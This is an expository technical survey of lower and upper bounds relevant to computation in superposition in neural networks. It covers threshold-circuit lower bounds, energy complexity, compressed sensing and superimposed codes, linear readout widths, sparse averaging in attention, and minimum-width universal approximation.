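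Williams had doubts about OVC well before these announcements. The 2024 paper presents the search for short sums of equality matrices as a possible way to refute it, and calls the sums found by computer surprisingly small. The paper also shows that either outcome of the search would give a new circuit lower bound. If disjointness has no short sum, it needs exponentially many gates in one type of depth-two circuit. If it has one, OVC is false, and the resulting algorithms imply a lower bound for another type of circuit.

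The limits on narrow layers don't depend on the sparsity assumption, since the region count and the argument from equality questions are both unconditional.

### Lower bounds for depth-two threshold circuits

Several lower bounds for depth-two threshold circuits are also unconditional, but the functions they apply to are much less familiar than disjointness.

| Result | Hard function of n bits | Resources it needs at depth two |
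|---|---|---|
| Kane and Williams, 2015 | Andreev's function, computable in linear time | about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires |
| Williams, 2018 | for every exponent c, some function in NP | more than n^c gates, if the output is a plain weighted sum |
| Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) | for every ε > 0, some function in E^NP | more than n^(2.5−ε) gates |
| Nag (2026) | some function in E^NP | about n³ wires |

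The first and last rows leave out logarithmic factors. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. E^NP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in 2^(O(n)) steps if it can get the answer to any NP question in one step. Most problems in E^NP are far too hard for a computer to solve in practice, so a bound for E^NP is weaker evidence than a bound of the same size for Andreev's function.

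The 2018 result also applies to ReLU networks, so for any polynomial size, some function in NP can't be computed exactly by a network of that size with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output. The argument about OVC turns a small circuit into a fast algorithm, whereas this proof uses a fast algorithm for analysing circuits to obtain a function that small circuits can't compute. The algorithm sums products of a few gates over all 2ⁿ inputs in far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. It builds on a 1974 method that counts the solutions of a subset-sum problem in about 2^(n/2) steps.

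In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen and colleagues use the same general strategy when the output is a threshold gate. They keep a small random set of variables free and fix the others, which usually makes all but about n^(2−ε/2) of the n^(2.5−ε) gates constant. An earlier method could analyse circuits of that smaller size, but each setting of the fixed variables leaves a different circuit, and there are too many to treat separately. They show that a short list of polynomials covers all of them. Before this, the best lower bound on the number of gates had stayed just below n² for a decade.

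Nag's *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* counts only the wires attached to the free variables and reaches a lower bound of order n³/log¹² n wires. The bound holds even for circuits that do only slightly better than guessing. Neither 2026 bound implies the other, because a circuit with G gates in its first layer has between G and about nG wires. So n³ wires guarantee only about n² gates, and n^2.5 gates guarantee only about n^2.5 wires.

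None of these bounds applies to the tasks in the superposition papers. A depth-two threshold circuit can decide disjointness for n pairs of bits with n + 1 gates, one for each pair and one for the output. The theorems in the table concern circuits with far more gates than inputs, and in that range complexity theorists have trouble proving that any explicit function is hard. Superposition concerns layers with fewer neurons than features, where simple functions are provably hard on dense inputs. The lack of strong bounds for threshold circuits therefore doesn't leave open the possibility that superposition works on dense inputs in such layers.

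If the first layer's weights are at most polynomial in n, however, exponential lower bounds at depth two have long been known for functions as simple as the inner product modulo 2, as Nag notes. A depth-two network whose weights have O(log n) bits therefore needs exponentially many threshold gates to compute whether the number of true ANDs is odd. This lower bound also does not apply to sparse inputs, because for fixed k the number of admissible inputs is only polynomial, and a circuit can use one gate for each input on which the answer is 1.

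### Circuits with few active gates

Superposition papers often assume that a computation is sparse throughout, meaning that few of its intermediate features are active at once. Hänni and colleagues, for example, use narrow networks to emulate circuits in which only a few gates per layer are active on any input. Circuit theorists had already studied such circuits. They define a circuit's energy as the largest number of its gates that output a non-zero value on any one input.

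Dinesh, Otiv and Sarma (2018), in *New Bounds for Energy Complexity of Boolean Functions*, trace this measure to the Soviet mathematician Vaintsvaig, who called it the power of a circuit. In 2006 Kei Uchizawa, Rodney Douglas and Wolfgang Maass introduced it for threshold circuits as a model of the brain, where active nerve cells use a lot of energy. They related it to decision trees that use a threshold test to choose between two branches at each step. A tree with q leaves yields a threshold circuit with O(q) gates and energy O(log q), so functions computed by small trees of this kind have small circuits with sparse activity.

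The energy needed to compute a function depends heavily on the type of gate. A single threshold gate computes the OR of n bits with an energy of 1. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Relationship between Energy Complexity and other Boolean Function Measures* that the same function needs an energy of order √n with two-input AND and OR gates and NOT gates. Without NOT gates, no energy can be saved, since, as Dinesh and colleagues point out, every AND and OR gate outputs 1 when all inputs are 1, so the energy equals the number of gates.

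Limiting energy alone doesn't rule out any function if the circuit can be large enough. A circuit with one gate for each accepted input has an energy of 2, because at most one of those gates can be active at a time, along with the output gate. But this circuit can need up to 2ⁿ gates, so the useful question is how much limiting energy increases the circuit's size.

### A bound from rank

Uchizawa and Abe (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy*, answer this with an inequality. In their notation, a circuit has size s, depth d and energy e, and its weights are whole numbers between −w and w. Here d is the depth of the circuit, not the width of a layer. The circuit reads two strings x and y of n bits each. Its outputs fill a table M with one row for each x and one column for each y. Write rk(M) for the rank of this table in arithmetic modulo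 2. For circuits with an energy of at least 11, the inequality is

log rk(M) ≤ e · d · (log s + log w + log n).

The proof counts the possible patterns of activity:

1. Apart from the output gate, at most e − 1 gates are active on any input. The number of possible patterns is therefore at most about s^(e−1), far below the 2^s patterns that a circuit without an energy limit might have.
2. The table M is the sum of one smaller table per accepting pattern, which marks the inputs that produce that pattern. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so it remains to bound the rank of each smaller table.
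3. Once the pattern is fixed, the output of every earlier gate is known, so each gate reduces to a threshold test on x and y alone. The part of its weighted sum that comes from x can take at most 2nw + 1 values. For each of these values, the test depends only on y, so the table for one test has rank at most 2nw + 1. An AND of j tests has rank at most (2nw + 1)^j.
4. The pattern also requires all the other gates to stay inactive. Uchizawa and Abe express this condition by inclusion and exclusion, adding and subtracting the tables for larger sets of active gates. Because of the energy limit, they need only sets of at most e − 1 gates in each layer.
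5. Ranks multiply when conditions from different layers are combined. Over d layers, this gives a total rank of at most (snw)^(ed), and taking logarithms gives the inequality.

For disjointness, the table has full rank 2ⁿ, so the left side of the inequality is n. Rearranging gives

s ≥ 2^(n/(ed))/(nw).

A circuit with small depth and small energy therefore needs exponentially many gates to decide disjointness, even though n + 1 gates are enough when all of them can be active. Uchizawa and Abe also construct circuits with about (e − 1)(d − 1) · 2^(n/((e−1)(d−1))) gates, so the exponent in the lower bound is correct to within a constant factor as long as ed is well below n/log n.

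The construction helps to explain why depth and energy enter as a product. It divides the n positions into (e − 1)(d − 1) blocks and places e − 1 of them in each layer before the output. Each block has a group of gates, at most one of which can be active, that checks for a position where both strings have a 1. A layer that detects such a position can switch off the later layers, so the layers are never all active at once.

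The same method applies to ReLU circuits whose weights and activations have limited precision, if energy counts every non-zero output. The inequality then has an extra constant factor and its sum of logarithms is cubed, but the product of energy and depth stays the same.

### Sparse activity with dense and sparse inputs

A superposed network might emulate a circuit with five layers, at most 10 active gates in each layer, and weights of 1, 0 or −1. The circuit's energy is then at most 50. If the inputs are dense, the inequality implies that such a circuit needs at least 2^(20,000/250)/20,000 gates, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, to decide disjointness for strings of 20,000 bits. The obvious circuit uses only 20,001 gates, but on some inputs all 20,000 gates in its first layer are active. Requiring sparse activity inside the circuit is therefore a severe restriction when the inputs are dense, and it excludes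 one of the simplest functions of a list of ANDs.

This limit applies to the emulated circuit, not the network emulating it. In a random ReLU layer without biases, about half the neurons are active on a typical input, so the energy of such a network is roughly proportional to its size and the inequality hardly restricts it.

Now suppose that x and y have at most k ones each. The proof still works if M keeps only the rows and columns for these inputs. Uchizawa and Abe quote a textbook theorem that the rank of disjointness is then

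C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k).

The table also has this many rows, so no function of such inputs can have a higher rank. The logarithm of this number is at most about k log n. The right side of the inequality is at least ed log n, so once ed reaches k, the inequality allows every function at every size. With n = 10,000 and k = 10, the logarithm of the rank is about 111 instead of 10,000. The obvious circuit has an energy of 11 and a depth of 2 on these inputs, so the right side is about 585.

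The next table compares dense and sparse inputs for 10,000 pairs that share no features. In the sparse case, at most two features are active in x and at most two in y.

| Quantity | Dense inputs | Sparse inputs |
|---|---|---|
| possible combinations of answers | 2^10,000 | 50,005,001 |
| rank of the disjointness table | 2^10,000 | 50,005,001 |
| neurons required by the count of regions | 10,000 | 2 |
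| energy of the circuit with one gate per pair | 10,001 | 3 |
| bits needed to specify the order of the ANDs | 118,000 | 118,000 |

The first two rows are equal because both count the possible sets of true ANDs. These sets can contain any number of pairs in the dense case and at most two in the sparse case. Limiting the number of active inputs also makes the circuit's activity sparse, since an AND can be true only if both its features are active. A separate assumption that gates are sparse adds a constraint only in later layers, where a gate such as NOT can be active when its input is not.

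The last row stays the same because Adler and Shavit's counting argument uses only inputs with one active pair. Their lower bound of order √(m′ log m′) on width holds for both sparse and dense inputs, but dense inputs require m′ neurons, which is a much stronger bound. Sparsity lowers the width needed for freely chosen ANDs from m′ to about √m′, but not the number of bits needed to specify them. Most of this reduction in width is already present before the network computes anything, because without a limit on active features, just storing m features in readable form would take m neurons.

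## What does it cost to read features with linear or threshold units?

When at most k features are active, counting regions gives a lower bound of only about k neurons for storage. Whether so few are enough depends on how the rest of the network reads the features. Less restricted decoders can read features from much narrower layers than neurons and linear probes can, since these use only weighted sums of the activations.

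### What an unrestricted decoder can do

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long vector with few non-zero entries from a short list of weighted sums. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, published its central results in 2006. The stored vector h = x₁φ₁ + … + xₘφₘ is such a list, with one weighted sum per neuron. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses these results as its baseline. With suitable directions φᵢ in a space of order k log(m/k) dimensions, a decoder can exactly recover every x with at most k non-zero entries. For a million features with ten active, k log(m/k) is about 115.

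The decoder returns the vector x whose entries have the smallest total absolute value among all those that would produce the observed h. This is called ℓ₁ minimisation, an optimisation problem with m unknowns. Computers solve it efficiently, but a single layer of neurons has no similar way to compare candidate answers.

The choice of decoder matters even for two features in one neuron. Suppose the first feature adds its value to the neuron's value h and the second subtracts its own. As the features become rarer, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover nearly all of the features' variance, while Shi and colleagues show that no linear decoder recovers more than half. But if the features are 0 or 1 and never active together, a linear reading followed by a threshold does just as well as the ReLU, because h exceeds 1/2 exactly when the first feature is active, even before the ReLU removes the errors in the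 reading.

### Reading every sparse input

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be if each of m features has to have an ε-linear readout that works on every input with at most k active features. The random-sign argument for nearly orthogonal directions shows that order k² log m dimensions are enough for any fixed ε. For a million features, at most ten of them active, and ε = 1/2, it gives a sufficient width of about 22,100 dimensions.

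Their main result is a lower bound of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), which holds when m is greater than 5k³/ε². Linear readout on every input therefore costs roughly k times as much as ℓ₁ minimisation. The lower bound applies to any directions φⱼ and any readout vectors rᵢ. Let M be the m × m matrix with entries rᵢ·φⱼ, which has rank at most d. Its diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, since the readout has to be right when a feature is active alone. If d is too small, the following argument finds an input that some readout gets wrong:

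1. Call features i and j an interfering pair if rᵢ·φⱼ or rⱼ·φᵢ exceeds ε/k in absolute value. Take any group of m/(4k + 1) features and keep only their rows and columns of M. If d is below the claimed bound, Alon's rank bound for near-identity matrices shows that this smaller matrix has a large entry off the diagonal. Every group of this size therefore contains an interfering pair.
2. Turán's theorem, a classic result about graphs, gives the minimum number of pairs needed to put one in every group of a given size. Here the minimum is at least 2km.
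3. Each interfering pair contributes at least one large entry to M, so some row has at least 2k of them. Suppose it is the row of feature i.
4. At least k of these entries have the same sign. If exactly the corresponding k features are active, their contributions add up to more than ε, although feature i is inactive and its reading should be close to 0.

Applying Alon's bound once to the whole matrix would establish only a single interfering pair and give a bound of only order log m. The quadratic dependence on k comes from applying Alon's bound to every group and then counting the interfering pairs.

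Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to threshold readouts, which require only linear separability. The proof is nearly the same. If the layer is too narrow, some k features together shift a reading so far that it lands on the wrong side of the threshold. The bound also covers a ReLU with a bias, or any other increasing activation function, because such a function never reverses the order of readings. It can therefore separate active from inactive cases only if a threshold on the weighted sum already could.

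The proof works with M because the feature directions need not be far apart. For example, nearly orthogonal unit directions cᵢ can serve as their own readout vectors. Adding two neurons and extending each direction to (cᵢ, 3, 0) and each readout vector to (cᵢ, 0, 3) leaves the products rᵢ·φⱼ unchanged. The readings are as accurate as before, but any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9. Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this and show that the effect disappears if all directions and readout vectors have length close to 1. So a high cosine between two feature directions in a trained network does not by itself show that the features are hard to tell apart.

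### An older bound of the same form

Bounds like these long predate their use in neural networks. In 1964 Kautz and Singleton studied superimposed codes, which had uses in document retrieval. Each subject term has a d-bit codeword, and a document's record stores the bitwise OR of its terms' codewords. A search for a term returns every record that has a 1 wherever the term's codeword does. To avoid false matches on documents with up to k terms, the OR of any k codewords must not cover any other codeword.

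Random codewords achieve this with order k² log m bits. Each bit is 1 with probability 1/(k + 1). For a given term and k others, the probability that the term's codeword has a 1 at a given position and all the others have 0s there is about 1/(ek), where e is about 2.718. One such position is enough to rule out a false match. There are fewer than m^(k+1) ways to choose the terms, so the chance that any choice lacks such a position is below 1 once the number of bits, d, exceeds about ek² log m. For a million terms with up to ten per document, an exact calculation gives about 4,300 bits.

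In 1982 D'yachkov and Rykov proved that every superimposed code needs a length of at least order (k²/log k)·log m. So the upper and lower bounds on code length have the same form as those of Garg and colleagues, and they also differ by a factor of about log k.

The older theorem does not imply the newer one. A superimposed code stores bits and combines them with OR, while Garg and colleagues allow real numbers, weights of either sign and ordinary addition. A proof about which codewords cover others does not apply to readings in which positive and negative contributions can cancel. Still, anyone who knew the 1982 bound could have guessed the answer. Garg and colleagues cite neither paper and prove their bound using rank and Turán's theorem. Both tools were available by 2003, but their theorem appears to be new.

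### Typical inputs

The factor k² comes from rare inputs on which all k active features shift the same reading in the same direction. When the active features are chosen without regard to their directions, their contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel. With random directions, each contribution is about 1/√d, so k of them usually add up to about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. To keep all m readings accurate, this typical size must be smaller than ε by a factor of about √(log m), which gives a width d of order k log m.

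Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, makes this precise. Fix a set of k active features, then draw all the directions at random. Without noise, every reading is within ε of its correct value with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ).

For a million features, ten active, ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,530 dimensions, compared with 22,100 for the guarantee on every input. The theorem also covers features with graded values and noise in the stored vector, if the noise in each neuron is at most of order 1/√(log m). Vompa notes that researchers in hyperdimensional computing had already derived the same scaling in 2021.

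A probability over random directions is less informative about a network whose directions are already fixed. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) fix the directions and randomise only the input. They read the features with one ReLU layer with a suitable bias, which succeeds if its non-zero outputs correspond exactly to the active features. If the directions are spread evenly over the space and have small inner products, the layer succeeds with high probability for up to order d/log m active features.

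If the readout must succeed on every input, Gaussian random directions can handle only about √(d/log m) active features. The limit rises to about √d for an equiangular tight frame, a set of evenly spread directions in which every pair has the same inner product up to sign. The simplest example is three directions at 120° in the plane. With such a frame, a width of order k² is enough for k active features, without the factor of log m. This matches the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, (k²/log k)·log(m/k), up to a constant factor. An equiangular set in d dimensions has at most d(d + 1)/2 members, so when k is about √d, log m and log k are of the same order and the bound reduces to order k².

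### Every pairwise AND from a random code

For typical inputs, then, the order of growth was known, but not the constant. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), also titled *The Ball and the Box*, gives the exact constants for a harder task, in which one layer of threshold units reads all pairwise ANDs from the stored features. The directions are Gaussian, and the k active features are chosen at random. The unit for features i and j adds their two readings and fires if the total exceeds a bias θ. Without interference, the total is 0, 1 or 2, and only 2 should make the unit fire, so the obvious bias is 3/2.

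The interference in each reading is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of √(k/d). The largest of n standard normal draws is about √(2 ln n). Measured in standard deviations, the largest interference is therefore about λ₁ = √(2 ln k) among the k active features and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)) among the m − k inactive ones. With a million features and ten active, λ₁ is about 2.15 and λ₀ about 5.26.

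The first units to fail are those with one active and one inactive feature. Every pair of features has a unit, so one unit adds the highest active reading to the highest inactive reading, for a total of about 1 + (λ₁ + λ₀)√(k/d). This total stays below 3/2 if d is greater than 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)², or about 2,192.

A higher bias widens the margin for these units but narrows it for units whose features are both active. The lowest total among units with both features active is about 2 − 2λ₁√(k/d). Some bias between the two totals works if (3λ₁ + λ₀)√(k/d) is below 1, so d only has to exceed k(3λ₁ + λ₀)², or about 1,368. The best bias at that width is about 1.63.

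| Bias | Requirement | Width needed | k = 10, m = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | expected number of errors goes to 0 | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 2,579 |
| 3/2 | all outputs right with high probability | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2,192 |
| best | expected number of errors goes to 0 | 2k(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 1,518 |
| best | all outputs right with high probability | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 1,368 |

### Why can fewer expected errors cost more?

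Making the expected number of errors vanish takes more dimensions than making every output right with high probability, because errors come in clusters. A network that makes a million errors on one input in a thousand, and none on the others, is completely right 99.9% of the time but averages 1,000 errors per input.

Errors cluster here because the units share readings. Each active feature's reading is an input to the units for all of its nearly one million pairs. In rare draws, that reading is unusually high and many of these units fail together. Such draws hardly affect the probability that all outputs are right, but each adds many errors to the average.

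An expected value depends only on how often each unit fails, so it would be the same if the k(m − k) units with one active feature all had independent interference. The largest total interference among that many independent units would be about √2·√(λ₁² + λ₀²), or 8.03 standard deviations of a single reading. But the units share k active and m − k inactive readings, so the largest total is λ₁ + λ₀, or 7.40 standard deviations. The widths in the table grow with the squares of these numbers.

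In this example the difference is 18% with the bias at 3/2 and 11% with the best bias. The difference approaches a factor of two as log m becomes much larger than log k, and the four widths then tend to 16, 8, 4 and 2 times k ln m. Li and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴. All 4,096 simulated networks were correct on every output, but the exact expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

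The theorems hold in the limit of large k, and ten active features are far from that limit. Li and colleagues also give versions of the two reliability formulas that replace √(2 ln n) with an exact quantile of the normal distribution. For the same example, these give widths of about 1,457 and 739 instead of 2,192 and 1,368. But the new widths fall in the middle of a gradual transition. In simulations with larger k, about 30% of networks at the corresponding widths were fully correct with the bias at 3/2, and about 15% with the bias halfway between the two limits. So the numbers in the table are best used to compare the four requirements, not to choose a network's width.

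The k log m scale was already known. The distinction between the two requirements also has a precedent. Li and colleagues point out that researchers already knew in 1987 that the choice of error criterion changes the capacity of associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and retrieve them from partial cues. Li and colleagues contributed the four constants and the description of the transition.

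### Stored dimensions and readout units

All four widths count only the stored vector and leave out the threshold units, one for each of the 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs. If those units aren't counted, a narrower vector is enough. Li and colleagues show that threshold units can recover the individual features once d exceeds k(λ₁ + λ₀)², which is about 548 in the same example. A million such units followed by ordinary AND gates would compute every pairwise AND from a vector less than half as wide as the direct method needs. The direct method needs the extra width because its bias has to separate sums of two readings, each with its own interference.

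Storing the results for a later layer also requires width. Ten active features make 45 active pairs, out of 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs. If each pair has its own random direction, a formula of the same type gives a width of about 4,600 for reading the pairs back, more than three times the width needed for the features.

These results also assume random directions. According to Borobia and colleagues, the mean squared interference under any linear readout, after scaling each feature's own reading to 1, is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), or about 1/d when m is much larger than d. In their tests, random codes came within 0.05% of this minimum. They also measured 40 released matrices of feature directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe activations as sums of a few learned directions. All 40 had more interference than a random code of the same shape, by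 up to 20%. The excess nearly vanished when they trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised copy of a model, so it seems to come from what the model has learned. A 20% increase in squared interference would raise the required widths by roughly as much. Active features in real text are not a random selection either. Related features often occur together, which could cause more or less interference than the random model predicts.

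### Sparse averaging in transformers

Researchers in expressivity theory used codes of this kind before most of the work on computation in superposition. The codes appear in a 2023 analysis of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. Each position has a query vector and a key vector, each with d entries. The inner product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and the scores determine each position's weight in an average.

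Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study a task they call sparse averaging. The input has m positions, each holding a vector with v entries and a list of k positions. The output at each position is the average of the k vectors on its list. For one attention unit to do this, its query has to encode a set of k out of m positions in d dimensions, and each key has to read out whether its position is in the set. The positions correspond to features, the query to the stored vector, and the keys to the readouts.

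Their upper bound is a width of order v + k log m, with order log((k/ε) log m) bits per number for an error of ε. The width can be far smaller than the sequence length. By contrast, the size of a fully connected network's first hidden layer and the number of bits in a recurrent network's state must both grow at least in proportion to m on this task.

The lower bound comes from the set disjointness problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a set of items from a list of k and want to know whether they share an item. The sequence has two positions for each item. The first always holds −1, and the second holds +1 if Bob has the item and −1 otherwise. Alice's query lists the second position for every item she has and the first position for the rest. The average over the listed positions is −1 if the sets are disjoint and at least −1 + 2/k if they are not, so an attention unit with an error of at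 most 1/(2k) could distinguish the two cases. Alice only has to send Bob the query, which takes d·b bits at b bits per number. Since disjointness requires k bits of communication, d·b must be at least of order k. The upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

For the upper bound, the keys are random sign vectors. For any set of k positions, there is a query that has the same fixed score with all k keys and a lower score with every other key. Compressed sensing theorists call such vectors dual certificates and use them to prove that ℓ₁ minimisation finds the right answer.

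A single threshold on the scores therefore identifies any set of size k, at a width of order k log m. Garg and colleagues proved that threshold readouts need nearly k² dimensions when the stored vector is a sum of one fixed direction per feature. Sanford and colleagues instead allow the query to be any function of the whole set, so it can be adjusted to cancel interference in advance. Garg and colleagues leave non-linear storage with linear access as a question for future work, but the 2023 construction already answers it for threshold readouts.

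With unlimited precision, the factor of log m also disappears. Sanford and colleagues show this with cyclic polytopes, shapes in which every small enough set of corners lies on a common face. Li and colleagues use the same idea for a code with only 2k numbers. For example, the code stores the set {2, 5} as the coefficients of the polynomial (y − 2)²(y − 5)², which is 0 at 2 and 5 and at least 1 at every other whole number. The polynomial's value at any given point is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant, so a threshold unit can check whether a feature is active. But the coefficients can be very large. With ten active features out of a million, one of them can be close to 10¹²⁰, which takes about 400 bits to store.

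| How the layer stores the active set | How units read it | Width for every input with k active features |
|---|---|---|
| sum of feature directions | ℓ₁ minimisation | k log(m/k) |
| sum of feature directions | linear or threshold | from (k²/log k)·log(m/k) to k² log m |
| bitwise OR of codewords | threshold | from (k²/log k)·log m to k² log m |
| any function, moderate precision | threshold | k log m |
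| any function, unlimited precision | threshold | 2k |

So a complex operation in either storage or readout is enough to avoid the factor of k², but both require extra computation. Sanford and colleagues let a network of unlimited power compute the queries and don't count its size. Storing features as a sum of directions needs no such network, because each neuron that detects a feature can add that feature's direction without information about the others. In a small experiment, Sanford and colleagues trained an attention unit to average three positions out of 20, and it learned attention weights similar to those in their construction. However, its input listed the three positions explicitly, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can form such queries when its features are already stored as a sum.

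## Does universal approximation theory allow layers narrower than the number of features?

A code of 2k numbers can identify any k active features out of a million. This is consistent with several well-known universal approximation theorems, which require a network's widest layer to have at least as many neurons as the network has inputs. Those theorems concern inputs that fill a whole cube and outputs of any desired accuracy, while a layer in superposition receives sparse inputs and gives approximate or coded outputs.

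### What the classical theorem promises

A type of network is a universal approximator if, for every continuous function on a cube and every ε > 0, some network of that type stays within ε of the function throughout the cube. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) reviews the history of this idea. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that networks with one hidden layer of continuous sigmoid units are universal approximators. Kurt Hornik extended the result in 1991 to all bounded, continuous, non-constant activation functions. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that one-hidden-layer networks with a continuous activation function are universal approximators if and only if that function is not a polynomial.

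For any given function and error ε, the theorem guarantees that a wide enough layer exists, but it doesn't limit the width. For a function of one input whose slope is at most C, C/ε threshold units are enough, because each unit can add one small step. With more inputs, the standard construction divides the unit cube into small cells, and ten inputs with cells of side 0.1 give 10¹⁰ cells.

A capacity bound limits what a layer of fixed width can compute. The classical theorem is consistent with any such bound because it allows the layer to be as wide as necessary. Computation in superposition also does not require universality. The squaring layer for universal AND is not a universal approximator, because it can produce only quadratic functions, however wide it is.

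### How narrow can a deep network be?

Since 2017, theorists have also studied networks with unlimited depth and limited width. Their results depend on how they measure error. Uniform error is the largest error over all inputs. An Lᵖ error, such as the mean squared error, adds up a power of the error over all inputs, so a large error in a tiny region contributes little.

*The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proved that ReLU networks of width m + 4 can approximate any integrable function of m real inputs, with error measured as total absolute error. At width m, a network can do no better on the whole space than one that always outputs 0. For uniform error on a cube, *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* (Hanin and Sellke, 2017) showed that the minimum width for functions with one output is m + 1. *Minimum Width for Universal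 Approximation* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) gave the first exact minimum width for functions with several outputs, and *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) found that approximation on a cube needs slightly less width than on the whole space.

| Result for ReLU networks with m inputs and m′ outputs | Inputs | Error | Minimum width |
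|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, m′ = 1 | whole space | total absolute error | from m + 1 to m + 4 |
| Hanin and Sellke | cube | uniform | from m + 1 to m + m′ |
| Park and colleagues | whole space | Lᵖ | max(m + 1, m′) |
| Kim and colleagues | cube | Lᵖ | max(m, m′, 2) |
| Kim and colleagues, m < m′ ≤ 2m | cube | uniform | at least m′ + 1 |

Other activation functions do not avoid these limits. *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (2022) gives a lower bound on width of max(m, m′) for every activation function. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves that this width is enough for Lᵖ error on a cube with a large class of activation functions, unless m and m′ are both 1. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) extends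 Hanin and Sellke's range to several variants of ReLU.

The lower bound of m holds because, if the first layer has only m − 1 neurons, the input can move in at least one direction without changing the layer's weighted sums, and therefore without changing the network's output. Such a network cannot approximate the sum of the squares of its inputs, for example.

Uniform approximation needs the extra neuron because of enclosed regions. Suppose a function of two inputs is 0 at one point and 1 on a ring around it. In a ReLU network of width 2, the inputs that share the central point's output form a connected set that extends to infinity. This set must cross the ring, so the network is wrong by at least 1/2 either at the central point or at the crossing. If only average error matters, the network can confine its errors to a thin channel through the ring.

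These results define a network's width as the width of its widest layer. If the m inputs are features, that layer needs about m neurons, but the other layers can be much narrower. The network that Park and colleagues construct rounds each input to a fixed number of binary digits and joins the digits into a single number. For example, the inputs 0.25 and 0.5, which are 0.01 and 0.10 in binary, become 0.0110, or 0.375. A section of width 2 then converts this number into a code for the outputs, and later layers extract the outputs from the code. So even for dense inputs, the theorems allow a very narrow layer in the middle of a network.

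### Sparse inputs fill very little of the cube

Binary features (0 or 1) are easier to handle because they have only finitely many combinations. As Shin and colleagues point out, a weighted sum can give every input in a finite set its own number, so the width needed to fit any function on such a set doesn't grow with the number of inputs. For binary features, x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + … is such a sum. Park and colleagues show that a ReLU network of width 2 can fit any function on finitely many numbers, using about one layer per number. A network of width 2 can therefore compute any single function of binary features, sparse or dense. For 1,000 features with at most two active, the network would have about half a million layers and weights of up to 1,000 bits.

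Minimum-width theory therefore gives no useful lower bound for binary features. The bounds on superposition come from constraints that this theory does not impose, such as a limited number of parameter bits or readouts that use only weighted sums.

Graded features, which can take any value in an interval, have infinitely many combinations. If at most k of them are active, the inputs form a collection of flat k-dimensional pieces that meet at the origin. These pieces have no volume in the m-dimensional cube when k is less than m, so a network could be badly wrong on every sparse input and still have an arbitrarily small average error over the cube. Kim and colleagues remark that their results also hold on any compact set, since a continuous function on such a set extends to a surrounding cube. This argument extends the sufficient widths to such sets, but not the lower bounds, because a function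 that is hard to approximate on the cube may be easy to approximate on a small part of it.

Suppose a layer with two neurons must represent three features. If the features can vary independently, the inputs fill a solid cube, and any continuous map from the cube to a plane sends two different points to the same place. This follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, because the cube contains a sphere and any continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. But if only one feature can be active at a time, the inputs are just three edges of the cube that meet at a corner, and they fit in the plane as three spokes 120° apart.

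When two features can be active at once, the inputs fill the three faces of the cube that meet at that corner. These faces also fit in the plane without overlapping, as in an isometric drawing of a cube, where three faces form a hexagon. Inputs overlap only when all three features can be active at once, because the three directions can then cancel.

### When 2k dimensions are enough

For linear codes, which add up one direction per active feature, compressed sensing gives an exact condition. If the features can take values of either sign, a code separates all vectors with at most k non-zero entries exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. The proof takes two steps:

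1. Suppose two different k-sparse vectors have the same code. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and a code of zero, so some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent.
2. Conversely, suppose some combination of at most 2k directions adds up to zero. Move half of its terms to the other side of the equation, and the two sides are different k-sparse vectors with the same code.

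*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states this condition in terms of the spark of a matrix, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. The spark must be greater than 2k. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) credits the term "spark" to David Donoho and Michael Elad.

More than 2k directions can satisfy the condition in 2k dimensions. *Conditions for Unique Reconstruction of Sparse Signals Using Compressive Sensing Methods* (2017) points out that the condition holds if every square matrix made from 2k of the directions has a non-zero determinant. The directions (1, i, i², …, i^(2k−1)) for i = 1, 2, …, m have this property for any m, because the determinants are products of differences between distinct numbers. Twenty dimensions can therefore separate all inputs with at most ten active features out of a million. But the last entry of some directions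 is then close to 10¹¹⁴. Tiny errors in the code can change the decoded features completely, and stable linear readout requires far more dimensions.

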